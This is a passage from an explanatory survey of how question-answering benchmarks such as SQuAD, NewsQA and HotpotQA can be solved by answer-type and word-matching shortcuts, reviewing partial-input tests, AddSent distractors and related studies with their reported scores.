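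The ten-word limit on answers lowered these figures somewhat by capping exact match at about 95% on SQuAD and 87% on NewsQA. But the type score also uses neighbouring words, so the model may have learned some useful phrases that have little to do with type.

NewsQA probably suits the heuristic less because its stories are longer, some over 1,500 words, and so contain more competing candidates. A smaller share of its answers are entities, too. Nie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Question Answering via Answer Diversifying*, put it at 41.1%, compared with 52.4% for SQuAD.

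Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) used a stricter version of the heuristic in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* Their program picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question and returns an entity of the expected type from it. They trained only the type predictor for the task. The program gave the exact answer to at least 21% of SQuAD's questions. It can return only entities, which make up 41% to 52% of SQuAD's answers depending on the definition, so it solved roughly 40% to 50% of the questions it could have answered.

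The same rule solved only 6.3% of the questions in Quoref, even though about two-thirds of Quoref's answers are named entities. Quoref's questions are meant to require a reader to work out whom or what a pronoun or description refers to. One question asks for the first name of the person who purchases a revolver. The sentence about the purchase calls the buyer "he" and names only the seller, Big Ralph, so the rule would return the seller instead of the buyer, Frankie Bono, who is named in an earlier sentence. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues removed the questions that the rule could solve, BERT's exact match on Quoref fell only from 65.6% to 65.3%. Evidently, a benchmark's answers can be mostly names even when this kind of shortcut solves few of its questions.

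The rule solved 6.3% of Quoref's questions with the trained type predictor, but only 1.2% with a fixed table that linked question words to answer types. Both versions chose sentences in the same way, so the improvement came entirely from better predictions of the answer type.

### FastQA

Weissenborn and colleagues also built a stronger system, FastQA. It replaces the averaging of embeddings with a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a neural network that processes the passage word by word in both directions and can therefore use word order. FastQA relies on the two word-in-question features and a single summary of the question, without the interaction layer that most competing systems used to compare the words of the question and passage in detail.

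| System | F1 on SQuAD development set | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Plain BiLSTM | 58.2% | 48.7% |
| BiLSTM with the yes-or-no feature | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| BiLSTM with the weighted feature | 73.8% | 64.3% |
| BiLSTM with both features | 74.9% | 65.5% |
| FastQA (also uses the spelling of words) | 76.3% | 67.8% |
| FastQA with an interaction layer | 78.5% | 70.3% |

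The plain BiLSTM scored only two F1 points higher than the bag-of-words model. Marking which passage words also occur in the question raised its F1 by 13.6 points. Weissenborn and colleagues explain that a network with no information about the question must track everything in the passage that someone might ask about, whereas the marks let it focus on the relevant parts.

FastQA scored 77.1% F1 and 68.4% exact match on the test set, close to the 77.3% and 68.0% of BiDAF, which has an interaction layer. Adding an interaction layer to FastQA improved its results slightly but roughly halved its speed. The extended version correctly answered 589 questions that FastQA missed, but missed 415 that FastQA got right. The two groups of questions did not differ systematically in question type, length or the kind of reasoning involved.

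These results show that a system could compete on SQuAD in early 2017 without a complex mechanism for comparing question and passage. The shortcut alone may not be enough to score 77%, though, because a BiLSTM can learn much more than the heuristic. FastQA's lead of about 20 points over the bag of words might come from recognising names and their boundaries more accurately, or from capturing some of the relations between words in a sentence.

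Weissenborn and colleagues examined a sample of 50 correct answers and 55 errors from FastQA by hand. They judged that the heuristic would account for 44 of the correct answers (88%) and 35 of the errors (64%). They inferred that FastQA mostly learned the heuristic, and that other models with similar scores probably did too.

With samples this small, the true shares could easily be anywhere from 76% to 94% for correct answers and from 50% to 75% for errors. The researchers made the judgements themselves and report no check by anyone else. The correct answers could come from either the heuristic or reading, and some of the errors are ambiguous too. For example, FastQA gave the wrong date for Fresno's record low temperature in a passage that gives the dates of both the record high and the record low. Either type matching or imperfect reading could produce that mistake. The check covered only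 FastQA, so it does not support extending the conclusion to other models.

Weissenborn and colleagues did not test the bag of words with only one of its two scores, so their experiments also don't show how much type matching contributes on its own. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence from DrQA, a very similar network. Removing both features that link passage words to question words lowered DrQA's F1 on SQuAD from 78.8% to 59.4%, close to the plain BiLSTM's 58.2%, so word matching was clearly essential. Removing the labels for parts of speech and named entities, along with word frequencies, lowered F1 by only 0.8 points. This does not show that answer type is unimportant, because a network can often tell from a word's embedding and neighbours that it is a name or a date.

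DrQA also did much worse with more text to choose from. It reached 69.5% exact match when given the right paragraph, but a slightly simpler version reached only 49.4% when given the whole article. Chen and colleagues infer that many of the wrong answers came from other sentences on the same topic.

### Training on names alone

All of these neural systems learned from tens of thousands of questions written by people. Lewis, Denoyer and Riedel (2019), in *Unsupervised Question Answering by Cloze Translation*, trained models for SQuAD without any human-written question-answer pairs. They generated the training examples backwards, starting from the answer:

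1. A named-entity tagger finds the names, dates and numbers in a random Wikipedia paragraph, and the program picks one of them as the answer.
2. The program cuts out the clause around the answer and replaces the answer with a gap. This produces a fill-in-the-blank, or cloze, question. In one example, the clause says that a rugby tournament became the last stop on the calendar in a certain year, and the year is missing.
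3. A translation model rewrites the clause as an ordinary question. It learned to do this from five million clauses with gaps and five million questions from the web, with no pairing between them. The answer's type guides the choice of question word, so a time calls for "when" and a place for "where".
4. A question-answering model trains on the resulting passages, questions and answers.

Their best system, a group of five BERT models, reached 56.4% F1 on SQuAD's test set. That beats the logistic regression, which learned from human-written questions, but falls far short of the 90.9% that BERT reached after training on SQuAD itself. The method still relied on human labels, because the tagger had learned what counts as a name or a date from OntoNotes, which people had annotated.

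Models could learn from generated questions that made little sense. In one variation, Lewis and colleagues scrambled the clause instead of translating it. They dropped, hid and reordered words, then added a question word and a question mark. A classifier classified only 2.7% of the results as well-formed questions, compared with 92.3% of SQuAD's own. A smaller version of BERT trained on the scrambled questions still reached 46.1% F1, slightly below the 47.8% it reached after training on translated questions. Lewis and colleagues conclude that strong word matching between question and passage may be enough to do well on SQuAD.

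Picking the question word for the scrambled clauses at random lowered F1 from 46.1% to 42.1%. The only difference was whether the training questions linked words such as "when" to the right type of answer, so this link added about four points. This gap probably understates the value of answer types, since even the model trained with random question words could learn that answers are always entities, and BERT may already have associated "when" with dates before this training.

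Models trained on entity answers scored on average 8.9 F1 points higher than models trained on noun-phrase answers, although noun phrases cover far more of SQuAD's answers. Passages contained an average of 14 entities, compared with 33 noun phrases, and Lewis and colleagues suggest that the entity-trained models did better because they had fewer candidates to consider.

They also compared their best model with a version of BiDAF, an older architecture without language-model pre-training. Both were trained only on examples with entity answers.

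| Model | F1 on entity answers | F1 on other answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.5% | 47.9% | 16.6 |
| BiDAF with self-attention | 58.9% | 23.0% | 35.9 |

BERT outscored the older model by 5.6 points on questions with entity answers, such as names, dates and numbers, and by 24.9 points on the rest. The older model had learned only from generated questions, and it did poorly when the answer was a different kind of span from those it had seen. Lewis and colleagues attribute the contrast to BERT's pretraining, in which it learned general patterns of language from a large amount of text. They think this let BERT learn what role an answer plays in a sentence, so it could also choose a phrase in that role that was not a name.

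This explanation is plausible, but BERT also differs from BiDAF in size and design, and the comparison does not separate the effects of those differences from that of pretraining. The gaps also do not show that entity questions are inherently easier, because both models were trained only on entity questions.

Later results suggest that BERT's ability to generalise from names is limited. Nie and colleagues trained a smaller BERT model on generated questions whose answers were all entities, then scored it on SQuAD by answer type. Its F1 was 77.3% on entities and 60.2% on noun phrases, but 30.6% on clauses and 12.1% on verb phrases. Unlike verb phrases, noun phrases can usually replace a name in a sentence. The model's exact match on entity answers was 71.5%, although it had never trained on a human-written question.

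Adding longer answers to the training data raised the model's overall F1 from 60.6% to 66.2%, but lowered its score on entities to 75.7%. Nie and colleagues explain that a model trained only on names tends to choose names, which helps when the answer is one. A benchmark made up entirely of such questions could therefore favour a model with a narrower ability. They use this to explain why an earlier system that relied heavily on entity answers beat theirs on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, with an exact match score of 43.4% to 41.3%. They describe the answers in that version of the benchmark as all entities. Their system scored higher on the other five benchmarks.

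### Recent systems

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a type-and-word baseline with current large language models on SQuAD-style questions. *LiCQA* comes closest in method. It filters entities by type, then ranks them by how similar their sentences are to the question and how many retrieved documents mention them. It beat two older systems, DrQA and QUEST, on 300 questions that require evidence from several web documents. The comparison excluded BERT-based systems because of the computation they require, so the result does not show how the method compares with newer models.

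Other recent work measures how many words questions share with their passages. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports a single-word overlap of 53% in SQuAD and 46% in OneStopQA, another reading-comprehension dataset. *HeQ* (2025), a Hebrew benchmark designed to reduce such biases, also has less overlap than SQuAD. Less overlap should make word matching harder, but these figures cover whole passages and do not measure how close the shared words are to the answer.

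## Tests that hide most of the question

A program that uses only answer types and nearby words is weaker than a benchmark's leading models, so it may fail on questions that a stronger model could answer without understanding them. Researchers can look for such questions with a partial-input test, which hides most of the question from a trained model. The words "When did", for example, indicate that the answer is probably a date, but not which event the question is about. If a model given only those words still finds the answer, it did not need the rest of the question.

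### Keeping the first few words

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, ran the test on 12 datasets. One of their examples from SQuAD is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one date, November 2014, in a sentence about hackers who targeted Sony Pictures. BiDAF answered "November 2014" both when given the whole question and when given only the word "When". Adding other dates to the passage might not have made the full question much harder, because only one sentence closely matches its wording.

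The table shows BiDAF's scores on four datasets whose answers are spans. TriviaQA pairs quiz questions with Wikipedia articles, and QAngaroo uses knowledge-base entries with the answer missing. The last column gives the share of questions on which BiDAF reached an F1 of at least 0.5 from two words of the question. The other cells give exact match, then F1.

| Dataset | Whole question | First four words | First two words | First word | Solved from two words |
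|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 67.9 / 77.2 | 30.7 / 44.6 | 14.0 / 25.0 | 7.0 / 14.9 | 22.4% |
| NewsQA | 40.2 / 56.4 | 30.4 / 44.4 | 19.4 / 30.3 | 13.5 / 23.8 | 29.7% |
| TriviaQA | 44.0 / 49.3 | 20.5 / 25.0 | 14.4 / 18.5 | 8.6 / 12.5 | 20.0% |
| QAngaroo | 43.8 / 49.3 | 43.6 / 49.1 | 42.6 / 48.0 | 42.0 / 47.5 | 49.8% |

On SQuAD, BiDAF's F1 fell from 77.2% to 14.9% when it saw only the first word of each question, so it can answer few questions from that word alone. But the first word often does not reveal the answer type, especially when it is "what", the most common question word. The first two words identify the type more often, and showing BiDAF both raised its F1 to 25.0%.

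Four words raised F1 to 44.6%, but they often include content words that the model can match. The four-word version of the Sony question is "When did hackers get", and the model can find the right sentence by matching "hackers". The four-word score therefore reflects both type matching and word matching. The third and fourth words together added 19.6 points, and the rest of the question, about eight words on average, added another 32.6.

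Even the two-word score may include more than type matching, because a model can also recognise typical wording around an answer, as Sugawara and colleagues point out. This might help explain why BiDAF solved more NewsQA questions than SQuAD questions from two words, although news stories are longer and contain more candidates. The crowdworkers who wrote NewsQA's questions saw only a headline and summary, so they probably asked about the main people and events, and a model could learn to choose those. NewsQA's questions are also shorter, averaging 8.0 words to SQuAD's 11.8, so two words are a larger share of them.

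One QAngaroo query is "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", whose first word specifies the answer type much more precisely than "what" or "where" would. When BiDAF received only the first word of each query, its F1 fell by just 1.8 points.

A model can also do well on shortened questions for reasons unrelated to answer type. Sugawara and colleagues tested another neural network, the Gated-Attention Reader, on five multiple-choice datasets. On RACE, a collection of English exams with four options per question, it scored 42.7% with the whole question and 36.4% with only one word of it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Since type matching rarely narrows down multiple-choice options, they infer that the wrong options appeared less often in the passage than the right one, or not at all.

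### Unfamiliar fragments

BiDAF was trained on ordinary questions, and Sugawara and colleagues shortened the questions only for the test. A model that has never seen a one-word question may handle it badly even if the word is enough to find the answer. In a follow-up, *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019), they assume that a model trained on altered questions would reach the highest possible score on them. The 2018 scores are therefore probably low estimates of how much a model could do with the first few words, although lucky guesses among the candidates raise the scores.

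The follow-up also explains that if a model answers a question after researchers remove some of the information, the question can be solved without it, but if the model fails, another might still succeed. One test replaced every word in the question and passage with a part-of-speech label and a number, so that "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" became three numbered nouns. The same word kept the same number within a passage, so a model could match words without knowing what they meant. BERT, trained on text in this form, reached 61.2% F1 on SQuAD. This result mostly reflects word matching, because the labels distinguished numbers from nouns but not people from places.

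Fragments can also mislead researchers about how a model handles complete questions. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted words that seemed unimportant to a model's answer, as long as the answer stayed the same. This cut SQuAD questions to an average of 2.3 words without changing DrQA's answers. For example, they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and DrQA still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Human F1 fell from 80.6% on a sample of the original questions to 31.7% on the shortened ones.

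Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gave practice sites for both the Broncos and the Panthers. DrQA kept the right answer after the researchers deleted "Broncos", although the remaining words didn't show which team was meant. They attribute this to overconfidence on unfamiliar input, since the model's training had not taught it to assign low confidence to nonsense. When they trained DrQA to be less confident on such fragments, the average length to which questions could be cut without changing its answer rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, while its score on ordinary questions barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.0%.

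### Word matching and the hard subset

Sugawara and colleagues also measured how often word matching would find the sentence containing the answer. For each question in the 2018 study, they found the passage sentence that shared the most words with it, ignoring common words and differences in word endings. In SQuAD, where passages averaged about five sentences, this sentence contained the answer for 76.3% of questions. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6% on these questions and 66.4% on the rest. In NewsQA, where stories averaged 30 sentences, the most similar sentence contained the answer for 46.3% of questions. BiDAF's F1 on those questions rose from 59.7% to 70.9% when the researchers deleted all the other sentences, which removed most of the competing candidates.

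They then put a question in a "hard" subset if BiDAF scored zero when given only the question's first two words and the answer was outside the sentence most similar to the question. In SQuAD, 15.7% of questions met both conditions. BiDAF scored 38.7% exact match and 45.2% F1 on them, compared with 67.9% and 77.2% on the whole set.

Part of this drop comes from how they selected the questions. They removed those that BiDAF could at least partly answer from two words, and BiDAF would probably also answer these correctly when given the whole question, whether by the shortcut or by reading. Questions that it would fail in any form were more likely to stay. The drop therefore overstates how much BiDAF relied on the two cues. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. BiDAF's F1 of 66.4% on all questions with answers outside the most similar sentence implies an F1 of at least 49% on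 the hard subset, even if it answered every other question in that group perfectly.

Sugawara and colleagues read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset, 720 in total, to find out what made the hard questions hard. They did this without knowing whether a question was from the easy or hard subset or how the model had answered it. They first marked questions that had only one candidate answer, were ambiguous or could not be solved from the passage. For the rest, they recorded the least demanding skill a reader would need to choose the right candidate, assuming the reader already knew the answer type.

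| SQuAD questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Only one candidate answer | 23.3% | 10.0% |
| Ambiguous | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Word matching is enough | 59.1% | 21.7% |
| Requires paraphrasing | 18.2% | 26.1% |
| Requires outside knowledge | 22.7% | 47.8% |
| Requires several sentences or clauses | 22.7% | 17.4% |

The last four rows exclude questions marked as invalid for testing, leaving 22 easy questions and 23 hard ones. Weighting the first row by subset size suggests that about 21% of SQuAD's questions have a single candidate. This is close to the 22.4% that BiDAF solved from two words, but the samples are small, so the true share of easy questions with a single candidate could be from 12% to 41%.

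In 10 of the 12 datasets, word matching was more common among easy questions and outside knowledge among hard ones. NewsQA was an exception, possibly because so many of its questions were ambiguous. Across the datasets tested with BiDAF, the model's score on a question correlated only weakly with whether the question had a single candidate answer (0.15) or needed only word matching (0.27).

### Removing the whole question or passage

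In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on data with either the question or the passage made useless. For the passage-only version, they paired each passage and answer with a random question. For the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. Because the models trained on these altered datasets, they had already seen inputs like those in the test.

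The SQuAD results below come from QANet, a neural network that was near the top of the leaderboard at the time. The other results come from the Gated-Attention Reader on fill-in-the-blank questions.

| Dataset | Question and passage | Passage only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1% | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 38.3% | 25.6% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 52.2% | 41.8% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 40.8% | 50.6% |
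| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 36.7% | 54.0% |

On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial reading tasks, another model that saw only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of them. Scores on SQuAD looked so low by comparison that Kaushik and Lipton called the dataset "unusually carefully-designed".

This comparison favours SQuAD. Who-did-What gives an average of 3.5 names to choose from, so guessing alone would be right about 30% of the time, while a SQuAD passage contains thousands of possible spans. SQuAD also has between four and five questions per paragraph. A model that ignores the question gives the same answer to all of them, so it can be right only about once per paragraph unless several questions share an answer, and its exact match score could hardly exceed 20% to 25%. QANet reached 10.9%, so it had evidently learned something about which phrases crowdworkers tended to ask about.

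QANet scores 14.8% F1 without a usable question, almost the same as BiDAF's 14.9% with one word. The two models score similarly on complete questions, and a question word can only add information, so BiDAF's one-word score is probably a low estimate of what a model trained on one-word questions would achieve.

Kaushik and Lipton's test, which removes either the question or the passage, cannot detect type matching. This shortcut takes the answer type from the question and the candidates from the passage, so removing either one prevents both type matching and genuine reading.

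Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can contain shortcuts even when models given only part of the input fail, and they name SQuAD as a dataset that researchers had cleared because of such failures. They demonstrate this on natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise sentence supports or contradicts a hypothesis sentence. They split a code for the right label between the two sentences, so a model that sees both can read off the label, but one that sees only one of them has to guess. In the unaltered dataset, a model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, although people would consider that noun useless.

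Results also depend on what replaces the missing text. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each passage with an unrelated one and inserted the answer at a random place in it. Models trained this way scored up to 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the benchmark that adds questions with no answer in the passage. The same kind of model scored 89.6% with the real passages. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the models used general knowledge and grammar to find the answer. A phrase inserted into unrelated text is easy to spot, so the higher score reflects the replacement passages more than SQuAD itself. The score was 4.0% with Kaushik and Lipton's passages, which contained the answers to several questions among random words.

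### Partial questions and BERT

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, repeated the truncation test with BERT on five datasets. Like Sugawara and colleagues, they trained on full questions and shortened only the test questions. They also wrote a simple program that used the first word of the question to choose an entity. It returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", the first location for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". The table gives F1 scores.

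| Dataset | Whole question | First half | First word | No words | Entity program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6% | 36.4% | 22.8% | 49.5% | 30.0% |
| TriviaQA | 58.7% | 45.8% | 31.8% | 30.4% | 25.2% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5% | 61.4% | 50.3% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| QuAC | 33.3% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 17.2% |
| NewsQA | 60.1% | 43.6% | 26.3% | 13.4% | 11.3% |

On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored higher with no question than with only the question word. About half of the test questions have no answer, and a system gets full marks on these for returning nothing, so a system that never answered would score about 50%. BERT's 49.5% with no question probably means that it rarely gave an answer. Adding the question word made it answer more often, which lost it marks on the unanswerable questions.

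The same problem affects the entity program. A simpler version that returned the first person named in the passage scored 26.7% on SQuAD 2.0, although only about 13% of SQuAD's answers are persons and half of SQuAD 2.0's questions have no answer. Most of that score must have come from passages that named no person, where the program returned nothing. The program's score on SQuAD 2.0 therefore doesn't measure how many answers type matching can find.

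All five datasets in this experiment included unanswerable questions, so the gain from adding the first word is more informative than the scores. The gain was 17.6 points on Natural Questions and 12.9 on NewsQA, but only 2.2 on QuAC and 1.4 on TriviaQA. Trivia questions often begin with something other than a question word, and many QuAC questions depend on earlier turns in a conversation, which Sen and Saffari left out. The first word helped most on Natural Questions, where the questions are search queries from people who had not seen the passage, so the effect does not depend on crowdworkers rephrasing a sentence in front of them.

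### From partial questions to whole ones

A model that can answer from two words of a question may still use the rest when given the full question. To find out, researchers have to change part of the complete input and check whether the answer changes as it should.

Sen and Saffari negated the questions, for example turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader". Negation leaves the answer type and nearly all the words unchanged, so a model that relies on the shortcut should give the same answer as before. The negation had little effect on BERT, whose F1 against the original answers fell only from 73.5% to 68.9% on Natural Questions and from 60.1% to 52.3% on NewsQA.

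On SQuAD 2.0, the same score fell from 75.6% to 2.0%, but the drop may not reflect careful reading. 85% of the training questions containing "n't" had no answer, so BERT could have learned to return nothing whenever it saw the contraction. Ignoring a negation is also a narrower failure than ignoring everything after "who", because a model could do it while still using the other words properly.

Work on natural language inference shows that a model can use the full input even when a shortcut is available. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022), a model trained on the hypothesis alone was right 70% of the time, and one trained on both sentences was right 91% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger then took 300 examples that a simple or partial-input model had answered correctly and rewrote the premises so that the right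 label changed. A model that used only the hypothesis would give its old answer, which was now wrong. The model trained on both sentences was right 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% for the other. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but not proof that it is.

Elazar and colleagues tested reading comprehension more directly by giving models the full question with a passage from a different example. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 changed their answers 98% to 99% of the time, so they were using the passage. The answer-type shortcut also depends on the passage, so this result does not rule it out. Elazar and colleagues note that a model relying on word matching could score almost perfectly on this test, because a random passage shares few words with the question.

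Researchers do not appear to have repeated the shortened-question test on large language models in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), examines benchmarks for a different task, in which a language model must find the step where an AI agent made a mistake. In one set of 311 runs, a simple classifier that looked at each step separately found the mistake every time, while GPT-4.1, which saw the whole run, found it 58.8% of the time. The benchmark's creators had inserted the mistakes, and in nearly every run the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the mistake, which gave models another cue.

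Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the mistake. Models trained on the benchmark's labels lost between 31 and 99 percentage points of accuracy, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not, lost 4 and 9 points. Only the models trained on the benchmark depended heavily on the cue, though all of them had access to it. If the same holds for question answering, results from BiDAF and BERT, which were both trained on the benchmarks' training questions, may overstate how much a general-purpose language model relies on answer types.

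## Tests that add competing answers of the same type

Another kind of test keeps the full question and adds a distractor to the passage, which is text containing a tempting wrong answer. If a model answers "who" questions by looking for the only person in the passage, naming a second person should make it fail about half the time. A careful reader should still answer correctly, as long as the added text doesn't make the wrong answer true. To check this, researchers also need to test the altered passages on people.

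### AddSent

The best-known test of this kind is AddSent, which Jia and Liang (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. It adds one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph, in four steps:

1. A program changes what the question is about. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
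2. The program chooses a fake answer of the same type as the right one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, based on named-entity and part-of-speech labels, and gave each a fixed fake answer. For persons it is "Jeff Dean". The right answer to the ABC question is a proper noun that the tagger did not recognise as an entity, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
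4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or conflict with the right answer.

AddSent then runs the model on each surviving version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks a surviving version at random without running the model.

In one example, the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. An ensemble of BiDAF models correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

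They tested 16 published models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. The table gives the average F1 score of all 16 models, the individual scores of three of them, and the human score.

| | Original passage | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4% | 46.6% | 36.4% |
| Mnemonic Reader | 78.5% | 56.0% | 46.6% |
| BiDAF | 75.5% | 45.7% | 34.3% |
| Logistic regression | 50.4% | 30.4% | 23.2% |
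| People | 92.6% | 89.2% | 79.5% |

People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, mostly because the test keeps the worst result from up to five versions of each passage, so an ordinary slip on any version counts against them. On AddOneSent, which gives a fairer comparison, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost 28.8. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely went from a correct answer to a wrong one, they chose words from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

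The 28.8 points do not measure how much the shortcut inflates ordinary SQuAD scores. SQuAD paragraphs rarely contain a sentence written to resemble the question, and a model that AddOneSent misleads may still have used more than the shortcut to answer the original question.

### Type and wording together

An AddSent distractor contains an answer of the right type and also repeats much of the question, so a model could choose it through type matching, word matching or both. In the Super Bowl example, the original paragraph already named two quarterbacks, Peyton Manning and John Elway, and BiDAF chose the right one. The number of candidates alone therefore can't explain why it chose Jeff Dean after the distractor was added. The distractor also shared the words "quarterback" and "Bowl" with the question and included a number close to the question's 38.

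Jia and Liang's analysis suggests that wording mattered a great deal. Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those on which it failed. Questions of eight words or fewer also made up a larger share of its successes (32.7%) than of its failures (11.8%). AddSent always changes at least one word of the question when it writes the fake sentence, so a short question leaves few words for that sentence to match. The fake answer has the right type whatever the length of the question, so type matching doesn't predict this difference.

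Some distractors misled the model even though they contained no suitable answer. For "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

Two further tests add text without a planned fake answer. AddAny searches for ten words, drawn from the question and a list of common words, that most lower a model's F1 when added to the paragraph. The added text is gibberish, but it cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7% to 6.7%. AddCommon, which uses only the common words, cut it to 46.1%. The search can query a model thousands of times per question, so these scores reflect a very strong attack. Even so, strange text can evidently disrupt a model without giving it a competing name.

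### Separating type from wording

An experimenter can isolate type matching with minimal pairs, which are passages that differ in only one relevant respect. Suppose the question is again "Who repaired the harbour clock?" and the passage is "Ilse Brandt mended the clock in the spring." Each row of the table adds a different sentence to this passage, but a reader would answer "Ilse Brandt" every time.

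| Added sentence | Names a person | Repeats words from the question | Type matching alone | With word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain fell for a week. | No | No | Brandt | Brandt |
| Gulls nested on the harbour clock. | No | Yes | Brandt | Brandt |
| Tomas Reed sold fish at the market. | Yes | No | Brandt or Reed | Brandt |
| Tomas Reed photographed the harbour clock. | Yes | Yes | Brandt or Reed | Reed |

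If a model makes more errors with the sentence about the fish seller than with the one about rain, it is probably relying on type alone, since Reed is a possible answer only because he is a person. A model that answers correctly with the fish seller sentence but chooses the photographer is using nearby words to decide between candidates. If the sentence about gulls causes errors, shared words can mislead the model even without a second person. Errors after the sentence about rain mean that any extra text can disrupt the model's answers.

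A model that understands the passage should answer all four rows correctly, but correct answers don't prove that it does. A model could also get them right by treating "mended" as a near match for "repaired", without working out who did what.

With many such passages, the third row gives an estimate of how often a model guesses by type. Suppose each original passage names one suitable person, and the model answers a share *s* of the questions by picking at random from the candidates. If the altered passage has *k* candidates, accuracy falls by:

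*s*(1 − 1/*k*)

With one extra person, *k* is 2, and a fall of 10 points means that the model was guessing on about 20% of the questions. This estimate only works if the experimenter varies where the new sentence goes. If it always went at the end, a model that always chose the first person in the passage would give the same answers as before, and its score wouldn't fall.

AddSent corresponds to the last row, and AddCommon corresponds roughly to the first. Jia and Liang did not test the two rows in between, so their results cannot show how much a competing name matters by itself.

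### Weak distractors in HotpotQA

Yang and colleagues chose HotpotQA's eight distractor paragraphs for each question with tf-idf, a measure of shared wording that gives more weight to rare words, using the question as the search query. This finds paragraphs that repeat the question's words, but it doesn't ensure that they contain an answer of the right type.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) discuss a question in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. It is meant to take two steps, or "hops". One paragraph explains that the reserve protects bonobos, and another gives the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". The eight distractor paragraphs describe nature reserves, islands and a town in France, the Caribbean and Louisiana. One mentions goats and another mentions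 tortoises, but only the bonobo paragraph is about an animal. A reader can therefore find the answer without knowing what the reserve protects.

To see how often this works, Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately. It estimates how likely each paragraph is to contain no answer, then answers from the one with the lowest estimate. Although it cannot combine facts from two paragraphs, it reached 67.08% F1, close to the 69.76% of the best system they list from HotpotQA's leaderboard. When they cut the questions to five words, starting from the question word, it still reached 52.13%. As with the four-word SQuAD questions, part of this score may come from word matching. The bonobo question would become "What is the former name", which is enough to point to a sentence containing "formerly called".

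People can use the same shortcut. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 "bridge" questions, in which an entity such as the bonobo links the two paragraphs needed to find the answer. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37% F1, while another group who did not see the linking paragraph scored 82.06%. The students presumably read carefully, and the missing paragraph still made little difference, so the weakness is in the test as well as in the models.

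Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand to find out why one paragraph was so often enough.

| Type of question | Share |
|---|---|
| Requires both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph is enough because the distractors are weak | 35% |
| One paragraph is enough because the question has redundant details | 26% |
| Simple question that never needed two steps | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% |

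In the 35% of questions with weak distractors, entity type usually gave the answer away. One question asks what government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held a government position, so the question can be answered without using the film. The type here, an actress who held a government position, is much narrower than the "person" label an ordinary tagger would supply. With a sample of 100 questions, the true share with weak distractors could be between about 26% and 45%.

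Better distractors could make those questions require two steps, but they could not do the same for the 34% in the next two rows. For example, Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, so a question that also describes him in several other ways can be answered from that fact alone.

### What happened with harder distractors

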